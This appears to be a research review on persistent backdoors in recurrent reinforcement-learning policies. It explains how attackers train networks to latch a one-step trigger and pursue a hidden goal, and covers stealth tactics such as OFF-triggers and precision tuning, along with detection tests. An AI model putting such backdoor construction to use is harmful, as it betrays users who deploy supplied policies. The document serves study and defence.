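# Persistent triggered behavior in recurrent and memory-based reinforcement learning policies

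## What is persistent triggered behavior, and where can the memory of a trigger sit?

Persistent triggered behavior is a kind of hidden misbehavior in reinforcement learning policies. A policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. Someone who controls the training can build a backdoor into that network, so that the policy performs its task normally until it meets a trigger, a pattern or event chosen by the attacker. The policy then follows the target behavior, which is the actions or goal the attacker wants. An ordinary backdoor produces the target behavior only while the trigger is in the observation, but the behavior is persistent if the policy's memory keeps it going after the trigger has gone. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) gave the first demonstration, in a small grid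 world where a trigger that appeared for one time step redirected the agent for the rest of the run.

### Policies, observations and backdoors

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) describe the usual loop in *TrojDRL*. At each time step t, the environment (the game, simulator or physical surroundings) is in a state s_t. The agent takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward r(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the agent's network weights to increase the expected total reward per episode.

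This model, a Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that receives the whole state therefore doesn't need to remember the past. Most real agents receive less than the whole state, because of walls, blind spots and noisy sensors. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent receives an observation o_t and has to infer the rest of the state, often from earlier observations.

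*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called Colorful Memory that requires memory. The agent starts in a room that holds either a ball or a key. It goes down a corridor, finds one ball and one key at the far end, and earns a reward only if it picks the object that matches the one in the room. By then the room is out of view, so the last observation does not show which object to pick.

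For the backdoor itself, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a compact definition. Let x be an ordinary input and f_δ(x) the same input with the trigger δ inserted. The backdoored policy π_bd stays close to a clean policy on x and close to the target behavior on f_δ(x):

π_bd(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x) and π_bd(· | f_δ(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f_δ(x)).

Both conditions concern only the input at one moment. They do not specify what the policy does one step after the trigger disappears, which is when persistent behavior begins. A definition of persistent behavior must therefore refer to the history, so that the target behavior applies if the trigger has occurred at any step so far.

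The attacker is usually a supplier. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish an outsourced trainer, who can alter the states, actions and rewards during training, from someone who tampers only with the training environment and so can alter only states and rewards. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, add the case of a user who downloads a finished policy and can spot suspicious program code but cannot detect a backdoor by reading the network's weights. These attacks are a realistic worry. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closes a research program of the US intelligence agency IARPA, point out that AI developers rely on public data and third-party models that no single organization can fully vet. Most studies of persistent behavior assume the more powerful attacker, the outsourced trainer.

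### One trigger, two policies

A memoryless policy π(a | o_t) chooses its action from the current observation alone. A recurrent policy π(a | h_t) chooses its action from a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at each step from the previous hidden state and the new observation: h_t = g(h_{t−1}, o_t). The function g is usually an LSTM or a GRU, two standard kinds of recurrent network.

Suppose a car drives one cell per step along a straight road to a junction. Its depot is to the right, but an attacker wants it to go left, to another yard. At step 2, a bystander holds up a marked card, which appears in one camera frame. With a memoryless policy, the backdoor can change the car's behavior only while the card is in the frame, and in this example it makes the car brake. The recurrent policy stores a single number m, which starts at 0, becomes 1 when the card appears, and stays at 1.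 Its update rule is m_t = max(m_{t−1}, c_t), where c_t is 1 if the frame contains the card and 0 otherwise. At a junction, this policy turns right if m_t is 0 and left if m_t is 1.

| Step | Memoryless: camera frame | Action | Recurrent: camera frame | m | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain road | drive on | plain road | 0 | drive on |
| 2 | road with card | brake | road with card | 1 | drive on |
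| 3 | plain road | drive on | plain road | 1 | drive on |
| 4 | plain road | drive on | junction | 1 | turn left |
| 5 | junction | turn right | road to the yard | 1 | drive on |

The memoryless car loses one step and then heads for its depot. At step 3 its frame shows the plain road, as it would at that spot in a clean run. The frame is the only input to π(a | o_t), so the action probabilities are the same as in the clean run, though sampled actions can still differ. The recurrent car also drives on at step 3, so nothing looks wrong until the junction, two steps after the card appeared. In a trained network, some part of the hidden state serves as m.

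A trigger is gone only when it no longer appears anywhere in the policy's input. Many game-playing policies receive a short stack of recent frames, so the trigger remains in their input until the last frame showing it has left the stack. A transformer policy's context window, the stretch of recent steps that it receives as input, can hold a trigger for longer.

An attacker with a memoryless backdoor has to keep the trigger in place. In the video game Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues stamped a 3×3 patch of pixels on a corner of the image, starting at a random point, and left it there until the agent lost a life. This took 20 to 26 states on average, depending on the type of attack, compared with 723 for a clean model with the same patch. Twenty states is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, which is quick, but much longer than the single step for which Yang and colleagues showed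 the trigger in their grid world.

### Where the trace can remain

An agent whose policy has no memory can keep doing harm after the trigger is gone if something other than the policy retains a trace of the trigger.

The clearest example of a trace inside the policy is Wang and colleagues' attack on two-player games between simulated bodies. They first wrote a program with two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as fast as possible, plus a yes/no variable that records whether the opponent has made the trigger move. The program would work as an attack, but a user who inspected it would find the variable. They therefore trained an LSTM to imitate the program without giving it the variable, so the network had to keep the record in its internal state. After the trigger, the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37% across four games. This drop alone does not show how much was due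 to the LSTM's memory and how much to the changed positions of the two bodies, because the trigger is itself a move in the game.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) models the same kind of backdoor by splitting the states into normal and triggered ones. This notation can hide the need for memory, because it makes the trigger's status part of the state, so the policy formally needs no history. In a deployed system, no sensor measures that status, so the network has to store it unless it is still evident from the surroundings.

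The surroundings often carry a trace of the trigger. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into the navigation policy of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and tested it in a real indoor space. The policy network takes a camera image and a laser range scan and has no recurrent part. When a printed patch lay on the floor, the robot carried out the target behavior (a turn, a full stop, or driving straight toward an obstacle) in 83.5% of trials with the main training algorithm. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

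Suppose this robot turns right, so that it faces another part of the room and the patch drops out of the camera image. If it then ends up in the wrong place, its new position is the cause, and a clean policy starting from there would have the same problem. If the robot instead stops in front of the patch, the patch remains in the camera image, so an instant backdoor can hold the robot there for as long as the patch stays.

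Some changes to the world are permanent, whatever the policy's memory contains. For example, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated car that begins to stop at an intersection, but drives on and hits another vehicle once the trigger is in view.

The attacker can also keep the memory outside the policy. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) pairs a memoryless policy with a "finite-memory trigger", a small controller that the attacker runs during deployment. At each step, the controller updates its memory state q from the old q and a partial observation of the system. It then uses q to choose whether to leave the environment's dynamics alone or disturb them slightly, for example by making a motor run a little out of time. "Trigger" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere, because the policy need not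 receive any recognizable pattern.

The test case is a robot on a 6×6 grid with targets that give a reward of 20 or 2 and traps that give −10. The robot normally slips to each side of its intended cell with probability 0.1. The attacker can change this probability to 0 or 0.3 at any step, and observes the robot's position 80% of the time. The policy's value, meaning its expected reward with later rewards counted slightly less, was 13.49 without interference and 1.27 with it.

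Much of this fall seems to come from the disturbances themselves. The policy behind these figures was allowed to give up as much as 20% of the best possible value to be easier to exploit. When Wei and colleagues required a policy that was optimal in the undisturbed grid, the value under attack still fell to 7.67. In both cases, all the memory is in q, and the policy's action probabilities at a given position are the same whether or not the attack is under way.

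A cruder version works with an ordinary instant backdoor. If the car's policy ties the card to "left", the policy needs no memory of the card, because the bystander only has to remember to hold it up again at the junction.

### The same-observations test

These cases can look alike in a video of the agent. Researchers can tell them apart by giving two copies of the policy the same later observations and letting only their memory differ.

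The tester runs one copy of the policy through a history that contains the trigger, and the other through the same history without it. Once the trigger has gone, the copies have hidden states h_k and h′_k. The tester then feeds both copies the same recorded, trigger-free observations o_{k+1}, o_{k+2}, … and compares the action probabilities π(a | h_t) and π(a | h′_t). Any difference must come from memory. The observations must be recorded because in a live environment the first differing action would change what each copy observes next, and the environment would again carry part of the trace of the trigger. If the policy also takes its own last action as an input, the tester must keep that input the same for both copies.

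A memoryless policy shows no difference in this test. The recurrent car shows one only at the junction, so the recording must include situations where the normal and target behaviors differ. A tester who replayed only straight road would wrongly conclude that the card had no lasting effect.

Clean recurrent policies also act differently after different histories, and in the ball-and-key task they have to, so a difference alone does not prove there is a backdoor. The difference should be toward the target behavior, and a clean policy given the same two histories should not show a similar one. The test also becomes less reliable as the replay continues, because a copy that has chosen "left" keeps receiving images of the road on the right, and a network may respond oddly to a sequence that its own actions could not have produced. The tester also needs to know the trigger, so the method can only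 explain a backdoor that is already known.

Yang and colleagues manually changed some of the network's internal values while an agent was moving toward its destination. The agent switched destinations, from the user's to the attacker's or the reverse, and still avoided the holes in the grid. The edit did not change the agent's surroundings, so the choice of destination must have depended on the edited values. The paper gives no counts for this result, but it is direct evidence that the trace of the trigger was inside the policy.

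### Timing and target

Backdoors differ in when the target behavior occurs.

| Kind | When the target behavior occurs | The car and the card |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | only while the trigger is in the observation | brakes at step 2, then drives normally |
| Persistent | continues after the trigger has left | makes for the yard for the rest of the trip |
| Fixed-duration | continues for a number of steps that the attacker set in training | crawls for ten steps, then drives normally |
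| Delayed | begins some steps after the trigger | drives normally, then turns left at the junction |

The categories overlap. Fixed-duration behavior is persistent behavior that ends, and delayed behavior may last one step or the whole episode. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call the older attacks "instant backdoors". They also object to open-ended persistence because an effect that never stops is easier to notice, so their own attack has a set duration.

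Delay also helps the attacker, according to Yang and colleagues, because by the time the behavior changes, the user can hardly tell which earlier event caused it. They compare the delay to the incubation period of a virus. Ashcraft and colleagues built a delayed trigger in Colorful Memory. Their Room Trigger is a color pattern on three wall squares beside the agent's starting position, and the target behavior is to pick the wrong object at the end of the corridor. Eight of their backdoored networks, all with GRU memory, used this trigger alone, and they picked the wrong object whenever it had appeared. The researchers kept only models with a 100% success rate, so the result shows that networks can learn the behavior but not how often training produces it. It also doesn't show what the networks store. They might remember the colors until the end of the corridor, or they might swap "ball" for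 "key" at the start and remember only that.

A trigger's length does not determine how long the resulting behavior lasts. A trigger that fits in one observation, like a patch of pixels, can start behavior that lasts an episode. Other triggers are sequences, such as four particular moves in a row by another agent. A policy needs some record of recent steps just to recognize a sequence, even if the sequence sets off only a single bad action.

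Attacks also differ in their target behavior. The simplest kind forces a fixed action, regardless of the rest of the observation. *UNIDOOR* (2025) lists pairs of triggers and actions for standard control tasks. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, a reading of −4.8 in one input makes the policy push the cart to the right. In a moon-landing game, a certain reading makes it fire the main engine.

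When a trigger changes a policy's goal, the policy still uses the same skills. In another environment of Ashcraft and colleagues, a simulated three-wheeled robot steers toward a red hazard instead of the green target, but it still has to navigate around moving obstacles, so each step may look like competent driving. Yang and colleagues define the two goals with two reward functions, one for the user and one for the attacker, and the policy must do well on whichever applies. In principle, the memory only has to record which goal applies, not a plan, because the policy can choose its actions from that record and its current observations.

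A policy can pursue a changed goal without using memory. In LavaWorld, a grid task with a strip of lava between start and goal, Ashcraft and colleagues applied a fixed arithmetic rule to every observation in the triggered episodes. Non-recurrent networks learned to walk into the lava in 98% of those episodes. They didn't need memory because the trigger was present at every step. Conversely, a fixed action can persist after the trigger is gone, as when a recurrent policy brakes after seeing the card once and never releases the brake.

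## How is a recurrent policy trained to keep pursuing the attacker's goal?

The attacker trains one network on two kinds of episode. In normal episodes, achieving the user's goal earns the reward throughout. In trojan episodes, a trigger appears for a single step, and from then on only achieving the attacker's goal earns the reward. The network learns both policies in the same weights, and the contents of its memory determine which one it follows. Yang and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, and later attacks mostly change one part of it.

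Yang and colleagues use an ordinary LSTM. They ruled out more obvious designs, such as two networks with a switch or one network with a separate output for each task, because an unusual architecture could make the user suspicious and the attacker may not get to choose the architecture anyway. An LSTM raises no suspicion in a task that needs memory, and the finished model performs well when the user tests it on normal episodes.

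### The grid world

The test environment is a square grid adapted from an online programming tutorial. The agent starts on the bottom row. The user wants it to reach a cell at the top right, while the attacker wants it to reach one at the top left. Holes lie at random positions, and the agent fails if it falls into one. The agent observes only the 3×3 patch of cells around it, so even a clean agent has to remember its earlier observations and moves.

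The trigger is a marked patch that appears inside this small window for one step. Yang and colleagues ran the same backdoored agent twice on the same arrangement of holes. Without the trigger, the agent went to the top right. When the trigger appeared only at step 12, the agent turned away and went to the top left.

### Two environments and one hidden variable

The agent trains in two versions of the grid. The normal environment always uses the user's reward function. The trojan environment shows the trigger at a random step t, and uses the user's reward function before t and the attacker's after it.

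The rewards are sparse. The agent receives +1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination, and 0 at every other step. If the trigger appears before the episode ends, the switch therefore only changes which of the two destinations gives +1.

To calculate that reward, the environment needs the same yes/no record as the car in the earlier example. This record, m_t, is 0 until the trigger appears and 1 from then on. The full state of the environment is therefore the agent's position, the positions of the holes, and m_t. The agent never receives m_t as an input. It sees the trigger at one step, and afterwards its observations look the same as in a normal episode. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a partially observable problem, with m_t as a hidden element of the state.

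A short calculation shows why training favors a network that stores m_t. Suppose that half of all episodes contain the trigger, that the agent never falls into a hole, and that nothing in its memory or surroundings still reflects the trigger when it has to choose a side. It goes right with some probability p, whether or not the trigger has appeared. Its average reward is then

½(2p − 1) + ½(1 − 2p) = 0,

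whatever the value of p. An agent that has kept m_t earns 1 every time. No choice of p can close this gap, so the only way to earn more is to carry the trigger forward in the hidden state.

The trigger appears at a random step t. Before then, a trojan episode looks exactly like a normal one, so the agent has to head for the user's destination in both. Because t varies, the network has to recognize the trigger at different points in the trip and remember it over different distances.

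### Choosing the next episode

Training one network on two goals can fail because neural networks tend to lose an old skill while they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues counter it by mixing the two environments throughout training and adjusting the mixture based on the agent's results.

Each time the algorithm updates the network's weights, it measures the agent's performance in the normal environment, P_c, and in the trojan environment, P_t. It then selects the trojan environment for each episode with probability 0.5 + P_c − P_t, limited to the range 0 to 1.

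Both scores start at 0, so each environment initially has a 50% chance of being chosen for an episode. Suppose the agent later reaches P_c = 0.9 and P_t = 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.1, and the next episode has a 90% chance of containing the trigger. If P_t then rises to 0.85 while P_c stays at 0.9, the chance drops to 55%. If the backdoor score is higher, with P_t = 0.9 and P_c = 0.7, the chance is 30%. Once the gap reaches 0.5 in either direction, the agent trains only in the environment with the lower score until the next evaluation.

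*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) used a fixed mixture instead. They ran eight clean environments and two triggered ones in parallel, and found that 10% to 20% triggered data often worked. A fixed mixture is simpler, but the attacker has to find a suitable share by experiment. The adaptive rule finds one automatically, but it requires testing the agent in both environments after every update.

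### The learning algorithm and the curriculum

The algorithm that changes the weights is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that has no special provision for backdoors. PPO estimates an advantage A for each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation. It then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, within limits. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

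min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for instance, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well gains nothing from being pushed above 0.6 in that update. Small steps like this probably also help to preserve both policies, since one batch of trojan episodes cannot overwrite much of the normal behavior.

The sparse reward makes learning slow, because the agent has to learn to find its way, avoid holes, and recognize and remember the trigger from a single number at the end of the episode. On a 17×17 grid, the agent needs about 16 moves to reach the top row, and an untrained agent moving at random will rarely get anywhere useful. Yang and colleagues therefore started with simple grids and gradually made them harder. Their learning curves cover, in order, a 5×5 grid without holes, a 5×5 grid with one hole, and a 7×7 grid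 with three. Training took significantly longer as the grids became more complex.

The researchers put the backdoor into "most" of the network configurations they tried, but give no count. For the detailed comparison, they chose two agents with the same architecture, an LSTM layer of 64 units followed by one of 32. Both agents trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. The clean agent trained only in the normal environment, while the backdoored agent trained in both. Backdoored agents generally took longer to learn a good policy.

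Ashcraft and colleagues trained GRU networks on a ball-and-key task, and in a broad set of runs, 242 of 360 backdoored networks (67%) reached 95% success on the triggered task. That figure includes networks whose trigger appeared at the end of the corridor, next to the objects, which is easier than having to remember the trigger. Training the GRU networks took hundreds of millions of observations, compared with at most 5 million for the non-recurrent networks in their lava grid. They also had to choose the initial weights carefully and let the error signal travel back only six time steps.

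Surprisingly, the backdoor did not seem to make the ordinary task harder to learn. On the clean task, 86% of the backdoored networks reached 95% success, compared with 50% of the clean networks. Ashcraft and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the extra training needed for the backdoor may have helped.

### How well did it work?

Yang and colleagues tested a clean agent and a backdoored agent over 1,000 trials per grid size. A trial succeeded if the agent reached the correct destination, which is the attacker's chosen destination once the trigger has appeared. On the training grid without the trigger, the success rates were 94.8% and 93.4%. The paper attributes both figures to the "backdoor agent", but the first evidently belongs to the clean agent. With 1,000 trials, a difference of 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance.

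The other grids show larger differences. All of them differ from the training grid in size, number of holes or both.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 0.928 | 0.946 | 0.549 |
| 11×11 | 11 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.906 |
| 11×11 | 22 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.701 |
| 15×15 | 15 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| 19×19 | 19 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
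| 19×19 | 38 | 0.952 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| 23×23 | 23 | 0.994 | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| 27×27 | 27 | 0.998 | 0.795 | 0.996 |

The backdoor worked worst on the smallest grid, where the agent reached the attacker's destination in only 54.9% of trials with the trigger. Yang and colleagues suspect that on such a short trip the trigger appears before the LSTM's internal state has settled. That may be part of the reason, but the holes also seem to matter. On a 7×7 grid without holes, the agent did respond to the trigger, and on the 11×11 grid its success rate fell from 90.6% to 70.1% when the number of holes doubled. An agent that changes destination halfway may face a longer or more awkward route. The success rate does not distinguish agents that missed the trigger from agents that noticed it and fell into a hole.

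On the 27×27 grid, the trigger worked in 99.6% of trials, but without it the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in only 79.5%, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. Most of these failures were probably unintended activations, in which the agent went to the attacker's destination although no trigger had appeared. Poor navigation is an unlikely cause, because the same agent crossed the same kind of grid almost perfectly when the trigger was present. Yang and colleagues observed such activations on an empty 23×23 grid.

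These activations also inflate the triggered scores, because the agent would have gone to the top left, the attacker's destination, in some of those trials anyway. A fairer measure is how much the trigger raises the rate of arrival there. On the 27×27 grid, the agent went to the attacker's destination in 99.6% of triggered trials and at most 20.5% of untriggered ones, so the trigger added at least 79 percentage points. It added at least 95 points on the 19×19 grid with 19 holes and at least 49 on the 7×7 grid.

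### What one grid world can show

The experiment shows that the attack is possible with a common learning algorithm and an ordinary LSTM. The trained policy changed its destination after seeing the trigger once, and it lost little performance on the normal task at the grid size used in training. It also retained the triggered behavior on grids it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorized particular routes.

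The table gives a much weaker idea of how reliable the method is, because it compares one clean agent with one backdoored agent, and another pair might have come out differently. On the 11×11 grid with 22 holes, for example, the backdoored agent beat the clean one by 8 points, which is not good evidence that backdoors improve navigation. The paper reports no triggered success rate for the training grid. It also does not specify when the trigger appeared in the 1,000-trial tests, which matters because an agent has to remember a trigger shown near the start for longer than one shown near the end.

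The task is also unusually convenient for the attacker. The two destinations are always in the same corners, so the network only needs to store whether the trigger appeared, and reaching either corner takes nearly the same skills. For a goal such as "follow this particular vehicle," the network would also need to store details about the target. The grid world doesn't show whether the same training would work for such a goal.

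### Missed and unintended activations

A backdoor can fail to activate after a real trigger or activate without one, and reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Yang and colleagues describe this tradeoff using recall, the share of real triggers that activate the backdoor, and precision, the share of activations that follow a real trigger.

They expect attackers to prefer precision, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 trips on the 27×27 grid and the attacker shows the trigger on 100 of them. At the measured rates, the backdoor activates on nearly all 100. If every failure without the trigger is an unintended activation, it also activates on about 2,030 of the other 9,900 trips. The user would probably discard an agent that goes to the wrong place a fifth of the time. Even at the 3.8% failure rate of the 19×19 grid with 19 holes, unintended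 activations would outnumber the real ones by almost four to one. A missed trigger harms the attacker much less, since the agent just does its job and the attacker can try again.

The sampling rule does not reflect this preference, because it pushes P_c and P_t toward equality, as if both mistakes mattered equally. It settles at half trojan episodes and half normal ones, although triggers would be rare in deployment. An attacker who cared more about stealth could raise the constant 0.5 so that most episodes are normal.

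Yang and colleagues suggest that a large penalty for activating the hidden policy without a trigger could also improve precision. They expect this to reduce recall, because a network that has learned to avoid false alarms will also miss some real triggers. More varied training grids might reduce unintended activations without lowering recall. They did not test either idea.

Ashcraft and colleagues tested a related remedy. Their backdoored agents often picked the wrong object when the colors on the walls merely resembled the trigger. They replaced four of the eight clean environments with "close-to-trigger" ones, in which the walls showed the trigger pattern with a few squares changed and the normal behavior still earned the reward. This reduced the unwanted behavior and improved the agents' overall results, though the paper gives no before-and-after figures. The method is more precise than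 a general penalty because it teaches the network to distinguish the trigger from similar patterns. It might not have helped on the 27×27 grid, where the problem seems to have come from unfamiliar surroundings rather than from anything resembling the trigger.

A trigger can also occur by accident, which activates the backdoor at a time the attacker did not choose. Ashcraft and colleagues color each wall square at random from six colors, so a particular pattern appears about once in 216 episodes on the three squares beside the starting position, and about once in 10 million on the nine squares at the far end.

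### The OFF-trigger

A user has plenty of time to notice a policy that never returns to normal. Yang and colleagues propose adding an OFF-trigger, which would return the agent to its normal policy after an ON-trigger has activated the malicious one. In the example of the car and the card, a second card would reset m from 1 to 0, and the car would be driving normally again by the time anyone inspected it.

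Yang and colleagues' method suggests how this version could work, though they did not build it. A third kind of episode would show the ON-trigger at one random step and the OFF-trigger at a later one, and the reward would change back to the user's after the OFF-trigger. The network would then have to learn a record that it can both set and clear. It could also mistake an ordinary scene for the OFF-trigger and end the attack early. Even without an OFF-trigger, one of Yang and colleagues' agents switched back to the user's destination after the trigger had activated the backdoor.

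The closest later work, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The trigger is a slight change in the robot's starting pose, which makes the robot fail if the instruction ends with the word DISRUPT but has no effect if it ends with RESTORE. The attacker alters 20% of the training demonstrations, using the same change of pose in all of them and each word in half, so the model has to learn that the word determines the outcome. RESTORE prevents the target behavior from starting, whereas an OFF-trigger in Yang and colleagues' sense would have to stop it midway, after both triggers had left the observation, and so would require memory.

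### Which parts of the method are necessary?

Later researchers varied the grid experiment's task, trigger and network. Wang and colleagues replaced reward switching with imitation of a hand-written program, and Yu and colleagues reversed the reward for only a set number of steps. Together, these later experiments help show which factors produce persistence.

Switching the reward is not enough to make a policy keep pursuing the attacker's goal after the trigger disappears; the policy also needs memory. In one of Ashcraft and Karra's tasks, an agent walks across a grid toward a goal, and the trigger is a T- or cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. Once the agent has seen it, only stepping into that lava earns a positive reward. Yang and colleagues switch the reward in the same way, but the network in this task was not recurrent. The agent still reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without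 the trigger and the lava pattern in 94 of 100 with it. It could succeed because the lava stays in place and is also the destination. If the pattern had vanished after one step, the policy would have had no memory of it.

A network with memory does not automatically keep pursuing the attacker's goal after the trigger has gone. The best evidence comes from *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents that use a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will develop. In two of the three systems studied, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, the world model has a recurrent state. The attacker first trains a clean agent, then alters only the world model and leaves the part that selects actions unchanged. The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the simulated scene for about 16% of the episode.

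Huang and colleagues directly penalize the difference between the agent's action and a fixed target action, instead of switching rewards. One penalty applies while the sphere is visible, and another applies after it disappears, for up to eight steps in the recurrent agents. A third term keeps the agent's behavior close to the clean agent's when the sphere has never appeared.

They then removed the penalties one at a time. An error of 0 means that the agent performs the target action exactly. In a task where DreamerV3 spins an object with a simulated finger, a clean agent scores about 0.92. With every penalty in place, the error was 0.017 while the sphere was visible and 0.008 afterwards. Without the penalty for later steps, the error was 0.018 while the sphere was visible and rose to 0.799 afterwards. In a drawer-opening task, removing that penalty raised the later error from 0.269 to 0.609.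 The attacker therefore has to train the behavior for the period after the trigger, as Yang and colleagues did by changing the reward for the rest of the episode.

Results with another attack support the same conclusion. *BEAT* (2025) describes a backdoor for agents built on vision-language models. One such agent, for example, stops cleaning when it sees a knife and puts the knife on the sofa. As in the grid world, the backdoored agent is defined to follow the normal policy until the trigger first becomes visible, and the attacker's policy from then on. Huang and colleagues adapted BEAT's training objective to their own agents. On simulated desk tasks with R2-Dreamer, the error was 0.524 while the sphere was visible and rose to 1.175 afterwards, about the same as a clean agent's. The original BEAT attack may still persist, since the adaptation changed both the kind of agent and the part of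 it that the attacker trains.

The third system in the study, TD-MPC2, plans from a short stretch of recent observations and has no long-running recurrent state. The full attack barely persisted in this system. On two standard movement tasks, the average error after the sphere disappeared was 0.866, compared with 0.880 for a clean agent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Huang and colleagues applied the later penalty over only two steps for this system. But when they kept the sphere in view for the whole episode, the attack destroyed almost all of the agent's performance on the task they tested, so the agent could respond to the trigger but barely retained it.

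TrojanWorld extends the principle to camera images and continuous movement, but it does not test Yang and colleagues' most striking claim. The sphere was visible for 80 steps in the finger task, whereas the grid-world agent saw its trigger once. The target was also a fixed action, which is simpler than navigating to a new destination. Each reported figure comes from only ten simulated episodes per task.

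## How does the network hold on to a trigger it no longer sees?

Training rewards the agent for keeping m_t, the one-bit record of whether the trigger has appeared, but does not determine how the network stores it. A recurrent network can keep a slowly fading trace, which must last until the agent finishes its trip. It can also form a latch, a part of the internal state that stays flipped after a brief input flips it. Yang and colleagues found latch-like units in their grid-world agents, although a slowly fading trace could look much the same over such short trips.

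### Inside an LSTM unit

An LSTM layer passes two vectors from one step to the next, the cell state c and the hidden state h. The cell state is the longer-lasting store, and the hidden state is the part of it that the rest of the network receives. In the standard version, which Yang and colleagues used, the layer takes an input x_t and computes:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

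z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c)

h_t = z_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so every unit in the layer has its own gates.

The forget gate f_t is the fraction of its old value that the cell keeps from one step to the next. The input gate i_t controls how much of a new candidate value, the tanh term in the fourth line, enters the cell. The output gate z_t controls how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state.

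A unit could record a trigger in its cell value. When the marked patch appears, the input gate opens and the candidate is close to 1, so the cell value rises by almost 1. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays close to 1, which preserves the value. The output gate can stay shut until the agent reaches a decision, so the record need not affect earlier actions. The car that turns left only at the junction could work this way.

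### A trace that fades

If the input gate is closed and the forget gate has a constant value f, a trace of size 1 shrinks to f^n after n steps. Its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln f, which is about 7 steps for f = 0.9 and 69 steps for f = 0.99. If the forget gate's total input is 0, its value is 0.5 and the trace halves at every step.

Small differences near 1 therefore matter a lot. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) states that a forget gate near 1 − 1/T has a characteristic forgetting time of T steps, after which about 37% of the trace remains. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) used this relationship to choose the gates' biases before training, a method they call chrono initialization. For a forgetting time of 100 steps, the forget gate needs a bias of about 4.6. Later analyses, reviewed in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks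 for Transfer Learning* (2026), found that the forget gate still largely determines how long an LSTM remembers under more general conditions.

In their attack on two-player games, Wang and colleagues assumed that an LSTM's memory of the trigger gradually decays and lasts for hundreds of steps at most, so they trained the victim to lose as quickly as possible once triggered. This is a sensible precaution, but a network that has learned to latch has no such limit on its memory.

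### A trace that latches

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) analyzes perhaps the simplest possible latch, a single unit that feeds its output back to itself. Its next value is tanh(wh + x), where h is its current value, x is the outside input and w is the feedback strength. If w is less than 1, the unit always drifts back to 0 when the input stops. If w is greater than 1, it has two resting values, one positive and one negative.

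For example, when w = 2, the update is h′ = tanh(2h + x). Without input, the unit rests at about 0.96 or −0.96. The table shows how the unit responds to different inputs from step 1 onward when it starts at about −0.96.

| Step | Input of 3 for one step | Input of 1 for one step | Input of 1 for three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.90 | −0.42 |
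| 3 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.80 |

At the start, the feedback contributes about −1.92. An input of 3 outweighs it and makes the unit positive, and the feedback then keeps it positive for good. A single input of 1 only moves the unit to −0.72, which then returns to its old resting value, but the same input flips the unit if it lasts for three steps. Bengio and colleagues showed that an input below a certain level can't flip the unit however long it lasts. For this unit that level is about 0.53, and stronger feedback raises it.

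Bengio and Frasconi's *Credit Assignment through Time* describes the same process for whole networks. Each resting state has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the network returns to it. The network stores a bit by being in one basin rather than another, and an input erases the bit by pushing the network out of that basin. In the one-unit example, the basins are the negative values and the positive values.

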